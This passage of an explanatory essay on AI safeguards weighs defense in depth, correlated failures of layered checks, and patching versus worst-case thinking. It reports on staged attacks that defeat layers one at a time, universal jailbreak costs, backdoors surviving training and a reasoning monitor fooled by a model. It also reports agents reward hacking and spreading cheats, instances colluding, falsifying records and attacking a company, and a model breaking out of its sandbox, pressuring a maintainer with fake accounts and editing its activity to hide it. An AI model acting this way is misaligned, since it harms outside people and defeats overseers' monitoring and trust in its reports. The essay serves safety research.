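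Dung and Mai stress that these judgments are tentative. A cross marks a non-negligible chance of failure but not its size, so the table can't be used in the formula to calculate a probability. They are also more critical of iterated amplification in the text than in the table, warning that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude. The most important limit is that all seven techniques are ways of building or training a model. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other safeguards that operate around it. It isn't very surprising that three ways of giving feedback to the same kind of model have the same weaknesses. A filter or a restriction on what the model can access might well fail under different conditions, but the table provides no evidence either way.

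### How often safeguards fail together

Researchers have since measured some of this overlap. Companies increasingly use language models to check other language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they do, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Adding another company's model as a second checker may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

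In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested actual safeguards for AI agents. Developers often check each action before it runs, because an agent can delete a database in one step. Yang used 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that a safeguard ought to stop. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

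Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors had been independent. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4 percent, slightly more than either judge. But the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. This gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, for the two judges and about 2.1 for the rules and the judge. Yang also found that improving one layer may not reduce the misses of the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had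 let through.

This is good evidence that mixing different kinds of safeguard works better than adding more of the same kind, at least against ordinary dangerous actions. It doesn't show that rules and judges are independent. The 1.3 percent is only seven actions, and Yang's formal tests could not establish independence. Some of the overlap between judges comes from cases that are hard for any judge, but estimates of that share ranged from 32 to 62 percent depending on the method. Fixed rules are also weak outside the areas they target. They missed 53 percent of a collection of actions from other areas.

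### When one AI's failure causes another's

Layers can fail together because they share weaknesses, or because a failure in one AI system causes failures in others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the second cause in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included an incorrect test, which correct code would fail. He told them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

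When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 percent of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a similar episode at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a shared library, although other agents later objected.

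The most relevant experiment for defense in depth added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though the record nearly always labeled it as rejected. Rejecting the cheats did not stop the idea from spreading. The formula for a shared cause leaves this out because it treats *q* as fixed, while in this experiment one agent's failure raised the chance that the next would fail.

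Encouragingly, the reviewer recognized almost every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents it was checking. A model that cheats in one role can evidently be a reliable judge in another, at least when the cheating is easy to see in the code. Vaid did not test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing accepted cheats, which would threaten a system of mutual checks more directly. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

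Some simple changes reduced the spread of cheating. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system accepted the cheat, 20 percent of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after acceptance. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also much more likely to cheat on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Developers who want AI systems to check one another therefore have reason to limit what those systems see of each other's work.

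### An attacker who lines up the holes

Yang's results come from a fixed set of actions that nobody had designed to get past the safeguards. An attacker would look for actions that every layer misses. Two safeguards that never fail together in testing might still both miss an action that a search would find. The industries OpenAI takes as models deal mostly with accidents, in which nobody is trying to make failures coincide. Critics of defense in depth for AI therefore argue that correlations measured under ordinary conditions are weak evidence about the adversarial worst case.

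The attacker in MIRI's dialogue needed few trials because each one showed whether a single bit was right. The same kind of feedback can defeat layers, as it can with a combination lock. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, which matches the figure for ten independent layers. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 100 tries, even though the dials are still statistically independent. Attackers can likewise get past layers one at a time when they can tell which layer stopped them and when a way past one layer still works once they have found a way past the next.

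In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered pipeline that had a 0 percent attack success rate on clearly harmful requests in earlier tests, but a staged attack succeeded on 71 percent of those requests.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compares how well a stack of safeguards withstands an automated attacker with what developers would predict from testing each layer separately. The study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The most effective was a guard model, a separate network that screens requests and answers. Without it, the other six layers together let through 57 percent of attacks, compared with the 47 percent predicted from separate tests. The best of the six let through 65 percent by itself. The study also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member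 alone.

All seven layers together let through 2 percent, but the guard model alone let through only 3 percent, so nearly all the protection came from one layer. The guard was also less dependable than that result suggested, since a different attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19 percent of the time. The exact rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems, which use much stronger models. But the stack without the guard also did worse than predicted on a second model, so developers shouldn't estimate a stack's strength by multiplying results from separate tests.

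### Catching the attacker between layers

Defenders of stacking can reply that real attackers have limited attempts. A search that needs ten billion tries is out of reach for nearly everyone, and even one that needs 100 may be risky for the attacker if somebody is watching. Barak recalls a colleague's remark that alarms do more than locks to protect houses from burglary. An attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to escape detection on every query.

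Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of alerting the developer, who then closes the account. An attacker who needs 100 attempts will complete them unnoticed only about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the chance of an alert is 5 percent, the figure falls to 0.6 percent. A layer that blocks few attempts can therefore still help a lot if it makes the attacker easier to detect. Extra layers also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

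Detection can also use information that a filter doesn't have. Barak points out that most people who ask a particular biology question may have good reasons, and a model often can't tell from one request who doesn't. A system that only flags requests can have a lower threshold, because a false alarm takes an investigator's time but doesn't interrupt the user. The same idea applies to an AI system whose individual steps look harmless. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safeguards around defense in depth, including monitoring of where a whole sequence of actions is leading.

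The reply assumes that somebody acts on the alerts and that banned attackers can't return under new names, which isn't always true. Attackers can also practice on a similar system that nobody monitors, such as an open-weight model, and bring only the finished method to the real target. A misaligned AI might not probe its safeguards. It could behave well until it had a plan that it expected to succeed the first time. Anthropic says that its classifiers make successful attacks very costly and that further layers stand behind them. This is plausible for attackers with modest resources, but nobody can tell how many people would be stopped without measuring what an attack costs.

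The skeptics are right that a developer learns almost nothing about a determined attacker by multiplying ordinary failure rates. But the layers can reduce expected harm without making a successful attack impossible, as long as they stop people who would otherwise have succeeded or delay them long enough for someone to notice.

### When another layer doesn't help

Many weak layers may be worth less than one strong one against a sufficiently skilled attacker. A company that expects an attack from a foreign intelligence service gains little from a fifth consumer-grade security product, because attackers who can get past four can probably get past the fifth with little extra effort. The same applies to a small team that has to choose between one good safeguard and several poor ones, because returns on effort increase at that scale and dividing the work may mean that nobody finishes anything useful.

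Layers also block legitimate use. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the model without safeguards refused 8 percent of harmless requests. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 percent of those requests. The full stack refused 83 percent, including 23 requests out of 100 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Some layers changed how the model answered, which affected what the other layers evaluated. A developer who had added up the separate results would have underestimated how often the stack refused harmless requests, as well as overestimated the protection.

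Such interactions make a stack harder to reason about, which matters most when the system inside it is very capable. Before trusting a superhuman AI, people might reasonably want one short argument they could check at every step rather than a dozen loose ones. Nobody has such an argument yet, and even a short argument can contain a mistake that everyone has missed. A developer who had one would therefore still have some reason to keep a second, different safeguard, provided it didn't make the argument harder to check.

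## The view that patching works because most risks do not fight back

The demand for designs that remove assumptions and the worry about layers failing together both come from imagining that something is searching for weak points. Some critics think AI researchers are too quick to imagine this. In most technologies, faults don't adapt to repairs, so engineers can fix one and move on to the next. If most AI risks are like that, a patch that makes a failure half as common is worth about half as much as a perfect fix, and developers can make progress without an equivalent of the password hash.

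### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky was wrong to compare alignment to computer security. Security is an unusual field, and people do most other difficult things without a security mindset, including raising children, which Pope considers an important analogue to training a neural network. A model in training faces nothing quite like a hacker. Once released, it may well meet users who want to misuse it, but it does not itself want them to succeed.

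Pope also disputes Yudkowsky's view that people who can break AI systems show more expertise than people who merely get them to work. In computer security, there are clear signs that an attack has succeeded, so people can show that they have broken a system. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model's goals are good. Yudkowsky can describe a model that ruthlessly maximizes its reward, but Pope doesn't think realistic models work that way, and no attack on a system will settle their disagreement.

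Yudkowsky and Pope also disagree about evolution, which Yudkowsky uses as a warning. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people ended up liking ice cream and using contraception. Pope answers that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, whereas developers can see a model behaving badly and stop rewarding it. This answer applies only to behavior that developers notice, and it doesn't cover what happens if somebody rewards bad behavior on purpose, which one reader asked about. Still, it gives a reason to expect more from patching a model than from patching a website's filters, since retraining can change the tendencies that produced the behavior.

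### Designs that look for the grader's mistakes

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, accept that some AI systems would constantly attack their safeguards, but they blame the proposed designs. In the designs they criticize, one part of the system proposes plans, a grader (which could be a person, another model or a formula) scores them, and the system's only goal is a high score. The grader will overrate some plans, and a system that searches for the highest score is in effect searching for those plans.

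This is a case of the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option that looks best also selects for errors in judging it. As with Garrabrant's random draws, the effect grows with the number of options. If a system chooses from a million plans, the grader will tend to have overrated the chosen plan by much more than if the system had chosen from only a few.

Turner and Baker illustrate the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who cares about working hard, or a boy who cares only about doing what she would judge to be hard work. She would see little difference between the two while they were young. As the boy who wants her approval gets cleverer, he finds that she slightly overrates plans that take him near the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush. Once he is far cleverer than her, he may find a meaningless string of scribbles that scores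 ten million in his model of her, where ordinary good behavior scores eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they wouldn't involve hard work.

They are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about grader designs. They expect a superintelligent system to exploit any grader, even one that only has to judge whether the system has petted a dog. But their criticism applies only to systems that end up wanting high grades, and training a model with a grader need not produce such a system. They would rather avoid building a system that works against its grader than try to design a grader it can't exploit.

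The two boys behave alike at first, so developers can't easily tell which one their AI resembles. It's also unclear how safe the well-meaning boy would be if his idea of hard work were slightly wrong. Suppose an AI has learned to value diamonds but would mistake an easily made fake for one. It has no obvious reason to look for fakes, since its training rewarded plans for making real diamonds. But in a new environment, it might come across the fake while planning and think it had found an easier way to make diamonds.

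### Airplanes and prisoners

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), defends patching more broadly. He was objecting to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of ability and use the AI systems available then for alignment research. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why planes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes an accident, regulators require inspections, and that kind of accident stops. Engineers also test planes, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs, so they can learn without a crash. Decker adds that they are not working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, and that they will use the same methods if someone invents flying saucers.

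Decker sees no difference in kind between training a model to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill everyone. He expects AI systems to do much of the work of monitoring other AI systems, and worries more about people ordering AI to do harm. A reader pointed out that AI 2040 would begin its pause only once there were capable systems to study. The same reader added that developers who train a model to behave well can't tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what they expect to see.

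Scott Alexander, another blogger, turned that second point into a story about whether Decker's method would work on Decker. In it, Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons enslave him and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops trying. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them super-strength. When he asks whether they fear a revolt, they tell him that beatings have fixed every problem so far and that they will deal with new ones as they arise. But the beatings taught him that escape attempts fail while the demons are stronger than he is, and they will not be stronger than the copies.

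The story assumes that the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone beat him, and Pope would say that training shapes what a model wants in the first place. Alexander's other evidence doesn't need that assumption. In July 2026 about 1,200 instances of OpenAI models, which the company had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate while working on a hacking benchmark and cooperated to cheat. Some falsified records of their work to pass a check that they expected in the scoring system, though OpenAI had never built one. Several hundred joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to find the scorer's code. A wish for high scores was apparently enough to make them work against the scorer. They did little to hide what they were doing from people.

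Airplane faults don't cooperate with each other, and a crack in a wing doesn't move to avoid an inspector. Alexander places AI systems somewhere between people and airplanes. He also concedes that cheating learned on badly made tests may not spread to other kinds of work, in which case patches could work in more cases than his story suggests.

### What a partial fix is worth

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains why both sides can be right about different parts of the problem. He had recently caught himself mixing up two arguments. The first concerns a misaligned model, which will try to get a harmful plan past its developers. He agrees with Yudkowsky that blocking only some of the strategies it could use is hardly any progress. The second concerns stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that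 adjusts a model's parameters in training, which isn't trying to kill anyone. If some of the models it might produce are dangerous, their existence alone is no cause for despair, because the risk depends on how common they are.

Suppose a model has 100 possible ways to get a harmful plan past its reviewers, and the developers block 90. If the model had a single try and picked one of the 100 at random, the chance of harm would fall from 100 percent to 10 percent. A capable model would instead look for a way that still works. If it has a 30 percent chance of recognizing each of the ten remaining ways before it acts, independently of the others, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

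| Ways left open | Chance of harm if the model picks at random | Chance of harm if the model searches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Almost all the benefit comes from closing the last few gaps, and developers usually don't know how many are left.

Now suppose a training process produces a dangerous model half the time. Developers change the data so that training can no longer reach four fifths of the dangerous models, and the remaining models keep their relative chances. For every 50 safe outcomes, there are now 10 dangerous ones instead of 50, so the chance of a dangerous model falls to 10/60, or about 17 percent. The odds have fallen exactly fivefold. If dangerous models had been rare at the start, the probability would have fallen almost fivefold too, from 1 percent to about 0.2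 percent.

The two examples can be combined. If there is a 50 percent chance that training produces a dangerous model, and such a model would have 100 open ways past the reviewers, blocking 90 of them lowers the chance of harm only to about 49 percent, because the model can search for the 10 that remain. The change to the training data lowers it to 17 percent by making a dangerous model less likely. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in training may be worth more than an impressive-looking improvement in the checks on a model that is already hostile. The training calculation assumes that the score doesn't reward getting around a check, which is false when developers train a model against its own monitor.

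Shlegeris also thinks people use worst-case assumptions for reasons that have nothing to do with an actual opponent. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under those conditions will also work under easier ones, even though they don't believe the assumption is usually true. Researchers can therefore study the adversarial worst case without claiming that it is likely, and showing that it is unlikely doesn't show that their research was a waste of time.

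### False assumptions and capable learners

The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* challenges Shlegeris's milder picture of training. It argues that no amount of intelligence can make a true assumption false, so if all the assumptions behind a training plan are true, the system is safe however clever it becomes. If one is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover that, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner, although they are trying to build a stronger one. The essay calls this situation adversarial even if the system has no hostile intent.

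In one of its examples, from biology, Michael Wade repeatedly bred from insect populations with few adults, which might have produced insects that restrained their own breeding. In some populations the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae instead, while in others the young took longer to develop or the adults became less fertile. Wade had selected for anything that kept the number of adults low. In another example, people train an AI programmer that is better than they are, rewarding it for code that performs well and penalizing it for security flaws. One day it writes a flaw that they can't detect, and they reinforce this behavior by giving the code full marks.

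The programming example is less conclusive than it looks, because sound code would have earned the same marks. As Shlegeris argues, how often hidden flaws appear therefore depends on how common they are among the programs the AI might write. Training favors hidden flaws only if they raise the program's score, for instance because leaving out a security check makes it faster. In that case, more training makes the problem worse, and patching visible flaws pushes the AI toward hidden ones. To judge whether a patch will last, developers need to know whether the bad behavior scores better than the good behavior it resembles.

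Another objection came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that a false assumption can wreck a nuclear reactor even though the reactor understands nothing, and that a very intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or even tell its operators. The essay's author replied that the relevant assumptions are about the learner itself, such as the assumption that a system trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans. This answers the comparison with reactors, but it doesn't show that a system able to exploit a mistake would have a reason to do so.

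### Pressure without malice in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, models did harm without any evident wish to do so. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

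Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond solving the exercise. The models still put considerable pressure on the safeguards. Mythos 5 spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to upload its package. When the repository's registration requirements blocked one approach, it tried another, which shows that a system can turn to the nearest unblocked strategy even when it is only trying to finish an exercise.

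Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When signs that its surroundings were real appeared just before it committed to its plan, the model mentioned that possibility in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45 percent of the time, with or without those signs. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier, even though no one was trying to defeat it.

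Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A developer who guarded only against deliberate deception would have had the wrong threat model.

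Other parts of the assessment support Decker. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and isolating them is an ordinary repair. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic missed the problem before release because it had never tested an exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Aviation engineers can also overlook a fault, but a faulty part does not spend a day looking for a way around the barriers, as an AI model might.

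A separate case from July involved tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Callahan reports that when the submission drew public scrutiny, the agent tried to conceal what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

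In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation in which they replayed the case for AISI. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

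The model also made bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and the ones that the researchers judged clearly invalid all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have gone both ways. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning favored conclusions that would let it complete the task, although they lacked the training details that could confirm this. If they are right, a model's tendency to favor completing its task can weaken a safeguard that relies on its own judgment of harm. Shlegeris's arithmetic for random faults would then underestimate the risk, even though the model wasn't plotting against its overseers.

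AISI's researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of samples, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1 percent or fewer. Patching may have worked very well, but these newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. The reasons models gave for holding back also matter. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, which may not stop a more capable model. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 7 and 32 percent of samples, although Astra usually stated that its tool results were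 fabricated.

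## Six questions that separate real gains from obscurity

A developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard doesn't need to pick one of these three views first, because each camp worries about something the others tend to miss. Their disagreements suggest six questions to ask about any partial measure. No source proposes the six as a set, but Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed principles for secure computers that anticipate several of them.

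| Question | What to ask | Who presses it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Does the measure work when the attacker knows everything except a secret that the defender can replace? | Yudkowsky and others who want to remove assumptions |
| Effort | How fast does the attacker's chance of success rise with spending? | Supporters of layers, who count a higher price as progress |
| Target | Does it remove something that every attack needs, or block one route? | Those who want to remove assumptions |
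| Independence | Does it fail for different reasons from the other measures? | Supporters of layers, and their critics |
| Reach | Will it hold against the strongest attacker or model that developers expect while they rely on it? | Those who want to remove assumptions |
| Visibility | Will someone notice a failure in time to respond? | Supporters of patching, who have to see a fault to fix it |

How much each question matters depends on whether the threat is a hostile model or an undirected training process, a distinction Shlegeris drew in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. If nothing is searching for weaknesses, an ordinary failure rate is informative, and the questions about disclosure and effort hardly matter. The questions about independence and visibility still matter, because an accident can also defeat two safeguards at once or go unnoticed.

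### Why a key is not obscurity

People who object to obscurity still accept some secrets, such as passwords and cryptographic keys. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from a technology policy center at Princeton University, argues that designers should be careful about which kind of secret they rely on, and gives two reasons for preferring keys. Designers can easily use different keys in different places, so losing one exposes only part of a system. And if a key is random, they can calculate how much work it would take to guess, whereas nobody can predict how hard a hidden design will be for an attacker to guess.

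A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values. Each added bit doubles the attacker's search but requires the defender to store only one more bit. Going from 40 to 80 bits doubles the key's length and makes the search about a trillion times longer. Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone typing one guess a second would need more than five days to try them all, but a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. The same computer would need about 3,000 years to try every twelve-letter password.

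Hiding a design gives the defender a one-time gain, which disappears for all attackers once one of them works out the design and publishes it. Suppose working it out takes 1,000 hours and 1,000 attackers use the answer. Together they have spent 1,000 hours. If each had faced a separate key that took 1,000 hours to guess, they would have needed a million. A leaked key also does damage, but the defender can replace it without inventing a new design.

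Even good secrets take work to manage. Smith (2012), in a review of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, approves of a later textbook's advice to keep secrets few, changeable and hard to guess. A fighter jet project of the late 1990s ended up with dozens of separately managed keys, which made it very hard to run.

AI developers have few real keys. A random choice of which transcripts to inspect can serve as one, because developers can draw a new sample every day. A filter's secret instructions don't work as a key, because attackers can find requests that get past the filter without seeing the instructions. Those requests may still work after the developer rewrites the instructions.

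### What an attacker's budget buys

Let *S*(*b*) be the chance that an informed attacker with budget *b* succeeds, where "informed" means knowing everything about the measure except its replaceable secrets. The budget can be money, time or computing power. *S*(*b*) never falls as *b* rises, because a richer attacker can always do what a poorer one would have done. For a random key of *k* bits, if each guess costs *c*,

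*S*(*b*) = *b* / (*c* × 2ᵏ)

until the chance reaches 1. Doubling the budget doubles the chance of success, and the defender can cancel this by adding one bit.

AI safeguards rarely behave so neatly. *S*(*b*) may stay near zero until the attacker's budget is large enough to find a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain, and then jump close to 1. A success rate measured at one level of effort gives only one point on the curve. A supporter of layers wants to know at what budget the jump happens, while Yudkowsky would look at what happens when the budget is very large.

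In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the cost of this jump. In July 2026, they tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak methods. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

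Experts then chose 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The success rate rose from about 6 to 77 percent for Grok and from about 2 to 46 percent for Gemini, so money alone is a poor measure of an attacker's resources. But the experts mostly succeeded where random search already had, so a cheap automated test can show a developer where a model is weak, even if it badly underestimates how often an expert would succeed.

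Finding nothing is harder to interpret. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would leave some 300,000 universal jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues give only a minimum cost for the two stronger models. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and they warn that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. Failing it is more informative, because it means the developer hasn't used defenses that other companies have already described and deployed.

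AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. *S*(*b*) had shifted far to the right but had not fallen at large values of *b*. Whether this matters depends on how much time attackers will spend. A rise from one hour to 40 hours might stop people acting on impulse but not someone willing to work on an attack for a year. A rise from one week to 40 weeks might stop both.

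Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of risk. They calculate the expected harm per year as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The developer gives a red team, a group hired to attack the safeguards, at least as many resources and as much information as novice attackers would have, and records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered.

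That delay shifts *p*(*t*). If someone with an unrestricted model would have a 40 percent chance of success after ten weeks, and getting past the safeguards takes six more weeks, reaching 40 percent now takes 16 weeks. People who give up sooner have a lower chance. The developer subtracts the harm attackers would do without the AI to get the risk the AI adds. The calculation covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it relies on expert guesses about how many there are and how patient they are. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But using it requires the developer to state those guesses, which reporting only a success rate does not.

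### Whether attackers can go around it

A measure that is hard to defeat may still be easy to avoid. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they built new versions using the same methods. Patching the copies blocks some routes but doesn't remove what the attacks rely on. The experts found ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found a similar or larger number in Grok 4.5.

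A better target is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object so that an attacker can't find an unguarded path. They also want the system to refuse anything that nobody has explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

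The thing every attack needs may lie outside the model. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, and Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking the models they tested varied more than a hundredfold. If several models offer equally useful help, attackers can use whichever is easiest to break, so strengthening the best-protected one may hardly reduce the total harm. Clymer and colleagues mention measures that help whichever model the attacker uses, such as making critical infrastructure harder to hack.

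Bypassing one safeguard is less useful to an attacker if another stands behind it and fails for different reasons, as the arithmetic of layers showed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or organizations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. Independence also matters for evidence. Shah and colleagues want the red team to be separate from the safeguards' builders, because a builder who overlooked a kind of attack is likely to overlook it again when testing.

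### How long it holds and who notices when it fails

A safeguard has to last as long as people rely on it. Developers can update a filter on their own servers, but they can't recall an open-weight model, so any protection inside it has to withstand whatever attackers can do for as long as copies exist. AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered their training data and found the filtering effective but not necessarily durable against further training.

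Nobody can test a safeguard against attackers who don't exist yet. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in. Another approach is to measure how quickly the work of keeping a model safe grows as models get bigger. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to hold one kind of risk below a fixed level as

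*B*(*N*) = *aN*^α

where *N* is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters, and *a* is a constant. If the safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, it keeps up as long as α is at most 1. With α = 0.6, a model 100 times larger needs about 16 times the effort, but with α = 1.15 it needs about 200 times.

Canale found an α of 0.60 for the computing needed to make small text classifiers resist attack. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. These results are encouraging, but they come from small or medium-sized open models, and in the Qwen tests the growth got steeper toward the top of the range.

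Extrapolating from small models also requires care because the total effort may be a sum of terms that grow at different rates. In that case, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the effort will grow later. Suppose the total effort is 100*N*^0.5 + *N*^1.2. At *N* = 1 the second term makes up 1 percent of the total, so a developer would barely notice it. At *N* = 10,000 it makes up 86 percent.

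Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the people retraining the model knew the trigger, they could remove the behavior with 128 to 256 examples, but when they didn't, it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five model sizes. In a simulation, Canale shows how measured safety could stay at 100 percent while hidden failures accumulate. This result depends partly on an assumption that undetected failures grow fastest, and it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. It does explain why a clean record is weak evidence of safety if it covers only the failures developers know how to detect.

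Saltzer and Schroeder compared a measure that reveals a break-in without preventing it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still get the plans inside but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner learns that the plans are no longer secret and can change them. They doubted that this would work well on computers, where a clever intruder can erase the traces. Smith reports that recording attacks has since become essential to every secure system, but their doubt still applies to an AI agent that can edit its own logs.

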